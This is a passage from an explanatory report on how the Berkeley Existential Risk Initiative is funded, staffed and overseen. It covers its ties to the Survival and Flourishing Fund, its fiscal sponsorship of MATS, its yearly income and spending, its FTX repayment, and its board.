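The sums have since grown much larger. For 2026, SFF expected donors to give $20 million to $40 million across a main round and three themed ones. The main round alone came to $63.64 million, more than twice the high end of its $14 million to $28 million estimate. Its funders were Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Part of the total depends on recipients raising matching money from other donors. CFAR, which received most of BERI's early grants, got $5,000 in this round.

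SFF is legally separate from BERI. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation holds SFF's fund. Survival and Flourishing Corp, a company whose chief executive is Ethan Ashkie, develops the software and handles some of the grants. BERI now applies to SFF for grants, and also serves as the charity that receives grants for some other applicants' projects.

Critch was the main person from BERI to work on SFF, which he set up with Tallinn's support while remaining BERI's president. In the first half of 2021, SFF recommended $898,000 of Tallinn's money for Critch's own work at CHAI, more than BERI had given CFAR for its venue. A group of assessors considered the grant using a process Critch had helped design, whereas at BERI it would have gone before a board he chaired.

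## How BERI is funded, staffed and held to account

BERI doesn't charge its university collaborators for its help, so donors have to pay for it. Donors can restrict a gift to a particular purpose. BERI can spend unrestricted gifts on anything that serves its mission, including its core staff, its audit or a small task for a new collaborator.

Open Philanthropy once recommended $150,000 for BERI's general support. It hoped the money would help BERI start new collaborations, but BERI could decide how to spend it. In February 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a more typical grant of $713,000 for work on AI risk management frameworks and standards, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Risk Management Frameworks (2024)*. BERI couldn't use that money to cover a payroll shortfall of its own.

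Most of BERI's money comes with conditions like these. At the end of 2024, $3.42 million of its $4.31 million in net assets was restricted, according to Siviq.

### A restricted gift for Stanford

In the first half of 2021, six assessors took part in the S-process of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) on behalf of Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $333,000 from Tallinn for BERI's collaboration with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), with BERI as the receiving charity. McCaleb was to add $14,000.

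The stated purpose was "general support" of the collaboration, so BERI could spend the money on, say, a contractor or an event, as long as it helped SERI. BERI couldn't move the money to its Cambridge or Oxford collaborations, which were listed separately.

The $333,000 was only a recommendation, and SFF warned that some grants might not happen if they proved too difficult to arrange, but this one probably went through. Grantable lists a 2021 gift of $1,596,000 to BERI from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away. The gift's description mentions SERI, FHI, CSER and the AI governance work of Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, the same four purposes for which SFF had recommended that Tallinn give BERI a total of $1,101,000. It also mentions BERI's work with CHAI and a programme for research engineers, which could account for the rest of the gift. Tallinn's money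 therefore seems to have gone through Founders Pledge to BERI, which then paid SERI's expenses.

BERI had to track this money separately from other gifts for the same group. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $210,000 for stipends on SERI's summer fellowship and recommended another $400,000 for the fellowship in June 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. BERI might have to pay a student's stipend and a web developer's invoice from different funds.

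### How fiscal sponsorship works

SERI was part of a university. Fiscal sponsorship is for projects that have no charity of their own, so donors can't easily make tax-deductible gifts to them.

A project's leaders first find a sponsor, a charity whose purpose covers their work. They sign an agreement with it on the budget, the fee and what happens if the project leaves. Donors then give to the sponsor and specify that the money is for the project. The sponsor takes its fee, pays the project's bills and reports the money in its own accounts. BERI offers its sponsored projects financial management, human resources, grant administration and help with legal compliance.

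Legal responsibility depends on the type of sponsorship. Educopia, another American sponsor, offers two common types. In its comprehensive model, the project is not a separate legal entity, and Educopia is responsible for the project's staff and everything it does. In the other, Educopia receives money earmarked for a group and passes it on as a grant.

The sponsor has the final say over the money in either case, since donors gave it to the sponsor. But some sponsors supervise a project closely and restrict what it can buy, while others leave its leaders mostly alone, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025).

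Sponsors usually base their fee on the donations a project receives, according to *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), a guide from NYLPI, a New York public interest law group. Educopia charges new projects 15 per cent of revenue for comprehensive sponsorship and 10 per cent for passing on grants. Tides, a large sponsor, charges 9 per cent, or 15 per cent on government money. A new project that raised $500,000 from private donors would pay $45,000 at Tides and $75,000 for Educopia's comprehensive service.

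BERI's fees are unclear. In 2024 it reported $673,250 of income from "program services", up from $279,826 the year before. Some of this may have been sponsorship fees, but BERI doesn't explain it in the tax return.

The largest project BERI has housed is MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars), a ten-week programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In 2023 its co-directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, were on BERI's payroll, according to Siviq. BERI spent $3.72 million on MATS that year, more than half of its total spending. BERI was in effect a comprehensive sponsor of MATS, although its tax return listed MATS as one of its programmes.

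MATS then became a separate charity, MATS Research. BERI transferred $1.52 million to it in 2024 and $450,000 in March 2025, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. MATS also lists about $20 million in cash from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Good Ventures in 2025, more than three times BERI's income for 2024. BERI had supported MATS until it could operate independently, as a good sponsor should, but it lost its biggest project when MATS left.

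### Where the money comes from

The EA Forum wiki gives BERI's funding by source from its founding to July 2022:

| Source | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Jaan Tallinn | Over $7 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Over $3.3 million |
| SFF | Over $1.6 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $100,000 |
| Other funders | About $5 million |

Tallinn and Open Philanthropy gave about 60 per cent of this. Adding SFF, which started with Tallinn's money, brings the share to about 70 per cent.

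BERI's funders since then are harder to identify. Grantable found $19.6 million in gifts to BERI from 2020 to 2024 in the tax returns of nine grantmakers. Of this, $12.9 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and most of the rest came from Founders Pledge, National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. These four gave 96 per cent of the total, but they largely pass on money for other donors, which can hide who the original donors were. For example, MATS's list of donations shows that Coefficient Giving and SFF both sent MATS money through the Silicon Valley foundation.

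BERI therefore probably still relies heavily on Tallinn and Coefficient Giving, though the tax returns don't reveal their exact shares. They also fund many of the groups BERI helps. In the 2021 round, SFF recommended $145,000 of Tallinn's money for CSER and $37,000 for BERI's work with CSER. If a donor like Tallinn lost interest in a field, a research group could lose its own grant and BERI's help in the same year.

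Restricted gifts limit the damage to BERI from losing a funder, since it can wind up a project when the money for it runs out. Its core staff are more exposed to a loss of funding. BERI's $891,498 of unrestricted assets at the end of 2024 would have covered about two years of its management costs, or little more than one year if those assets include the $385,903 of equipment on its books.

### Income and spending

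BERI's tax returns show how unevenly its income has arrived:

| Year | Income | Spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | $8.28 million | $0.67 million |
| 2018 | $1.67 million | $3.84 million |
| 2019 | $0.86 million | $3.51 million |
| 2020 | $1.95 million | $2.80 million |
| 2021 | $2.80 million | $2.45 million |
| 2022 | $6.86 million | $3.43 million |
| 2023 | $7.27 million | $6.95 million |
| 2024 | $5.76 million | $7.57 million |

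BERI ran a deficit of $1.81 million in 2024 because it was spending restricted money that it had received earlier, including what it passed to MATS, but its unrestricted assets rose by $194,343.

The main university collaborations cost $3.73 million in 2024 and MATS cost $3.22 million. The trial collaborations cost $196,602, less than 3 per cent of the total, so BERI can take on many new groups without spending much on each. Across all its programmes, BERI spent about $1.2 million on travel, nearly as much as it spent on contractors and other outside services.

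BERI's 2026 homepage figure of over $33 million in programme spending since 2017 is consistent with these returns. Total spending up to the end of 2024, including management costs, was $31.2 million, so the homepage figure must include at least part of 2025.

This also helps to explain BERI's statement that it "exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025", which could mean grants it received or paid out. The $8.26 million is almost certainly money that donors gave or awarded to BERI, because BERI made only $2.54 million in grants in 2024, and paying out $8.26 million in 2025 would probably have brought its programme spending since 2017 to about $37–38 million. On that reading, 2025 was about as good a year for fundraising as 2017, when Tallinn made his $5 million gift.

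### Returning the FTX money

The Future Fund gave away money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 after using its customers' deposits. On 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, Sawyer Bernath, then BERI's director, posted *Under what conditions should FTX grantees voluntarily return their grants?* (2022) on the EA Forum. He thought he would return BERI's grant money if it came from conduct he considered immoral, "even if that meant cancelling the projects it funded", but he didn't know how to tell whether it came from honest profits.

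Some people who replied thought charities should keep the money unless the law required otherwise. Brad West argued that the money would do far more good with charities than with a typical FTX customer, and that the charities had done nothing wrong. Geoffrey Miller doubted that returned money would reach the victims, and pointed out that a charity that returned it voluntarily might have to pay again after a court ruling.

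Another commenter, Jason, thought charities might not be entitled to keep unspent grants if FTX had funded them with customers' deposits, just as a thief's friend can't keep a stolen car on the grounds that he would put it to better use. He made an exception for money that a charity had already spent or committed in good faith.

FTX's bankruptcy team later recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. BERI announced in February 2024 that it had reached a settlement and returned everything it had received from FTX. This was consistent with what Bernath had written on the first day, but given the threat of legal action, it is hard to know how much of the decision was voluntary.

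BERI probably received well over the $100,000 from FTX that the wiki lists. Its 2023 tax return includes $389,745 for "return of grant funds" without naming FTX, but no other repayment of that size is known, and the date fits. If all of it went to FTX, BERI had received nearly $290,000 on top of the listed grant, perhaps for particular collaborations. BERI could afford the repayment, but it was equal to more than half of the unrestricted assets BERI had left at the end of 2023.

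### A very small core team

BERI had 36 employees in 2024, but its core team was small. In 2023 it had grown from Bernath alone to Bernath and Cooper. The best-paid employee in 2024 was Anthony Barrett, a senior policy analyst, who received $231,045 including benefits. Bernath received $160,308 and Cooper $129,655.

BERI's overhead is low. It reported management costs of $413,157 in 2024, or 5.5 per cent of its spending, and spent $4,176 on fundraising. The percentage makes overhead look a little lower than it is, because total spending includes $2.54 million that BERI passed on as grants. Without those grants, management costs are about 8 per cent of spending. BERI also counts much of its directors' pay as programme spending, which is reasonable when they spend their time hiring and paying people for research groups.

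The disadvantage is that a few people have to know how everything works. As deputy, Cooper once recorded 80 tasks in two weeks, none longer than two and a half hours. A new employee can't easily learn a job like that from a manual. If the director fell ill, dozens of groups might have trouble getting contracts signed or invoices paid.

To try to deal with this, BERI advertised in 2026 for a deputy director who could run the organisation independently "within 1 to 2 years", at a salary of $110,000 to $150,000. The deputy would manage project budgets, sponsorship agreements, tax filings and the annual audit, but would spend the largest share of their time, about 35 per cent, directly helping collaborators. BERI also expects to hire several more people within a year.

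BERI also looked for a deputy in autumn 2024, when Cooper was about to become director. Either nobody took the job or the person who did had left by 2026. Either way, BERI seems to find the post hard to fill, which is worrying because the deputy is meant to be the next director.

BERI has had at least one administrative lapse. On 5 March 2025, a few months after Cooper took over, California listed its charity registration as "Delinquent" and its status as "May Not Operate or Solicit for Charitable Purposes", according to Cause IQ, a nonprofit data website. Charities often get this status because of a missing form or fee, and BERI kept its federal tax exemption. But paperwork is especially important for a fiscal sponsor because its projects depend on its legal standing. It is unclear when BERI resolved the problem.

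### The board and the public accounts

BERI's board had three voting members in 2024, two of them independent. Critch, the chair, and Charles Jess Riedel, the treasurer, were unpaid and each worked about an hour a week. Each board member has to approve the tax return individually, and the new deputy will report to the board every quarter. But BERI told the tax authorities that it had no formal process for independently reviewing its chief executive's pay.

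Charity Navigator, a website that rates American charities, gives BERI full marks on several basic checks, such as having an audit committee, keeping records and making no loans to its officers. These safeguards are useful, but they don't measure whether a charity supports the right research.

BERI publishes more about itself than the law requires. As of July 2025, its web page offered annual reports for 2020 to 2023 and audited accounts for those years and 2017. An accountant only reviewed the 2019 accounts, which involves less checking than an audit, and the page listed nothing for 2018, when BERI was giving away Tallinn's money.

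The latest BERI tax return that is easy to find covers 2024. BERI has usually filed between August and November of the following year, and copies can take months to appear online, so as of late 2026 there are no detailed public accounts for 2025.

BERI also publishes a list of donors on its website, last updated in July 2025. It tries to name the person behind each gift, even when a foundation sent the money, so the list is more informative than the tax returns about who funds BERI. But BERI names only donors who have given explicit permission, and combines all other donations into a single total for each year.
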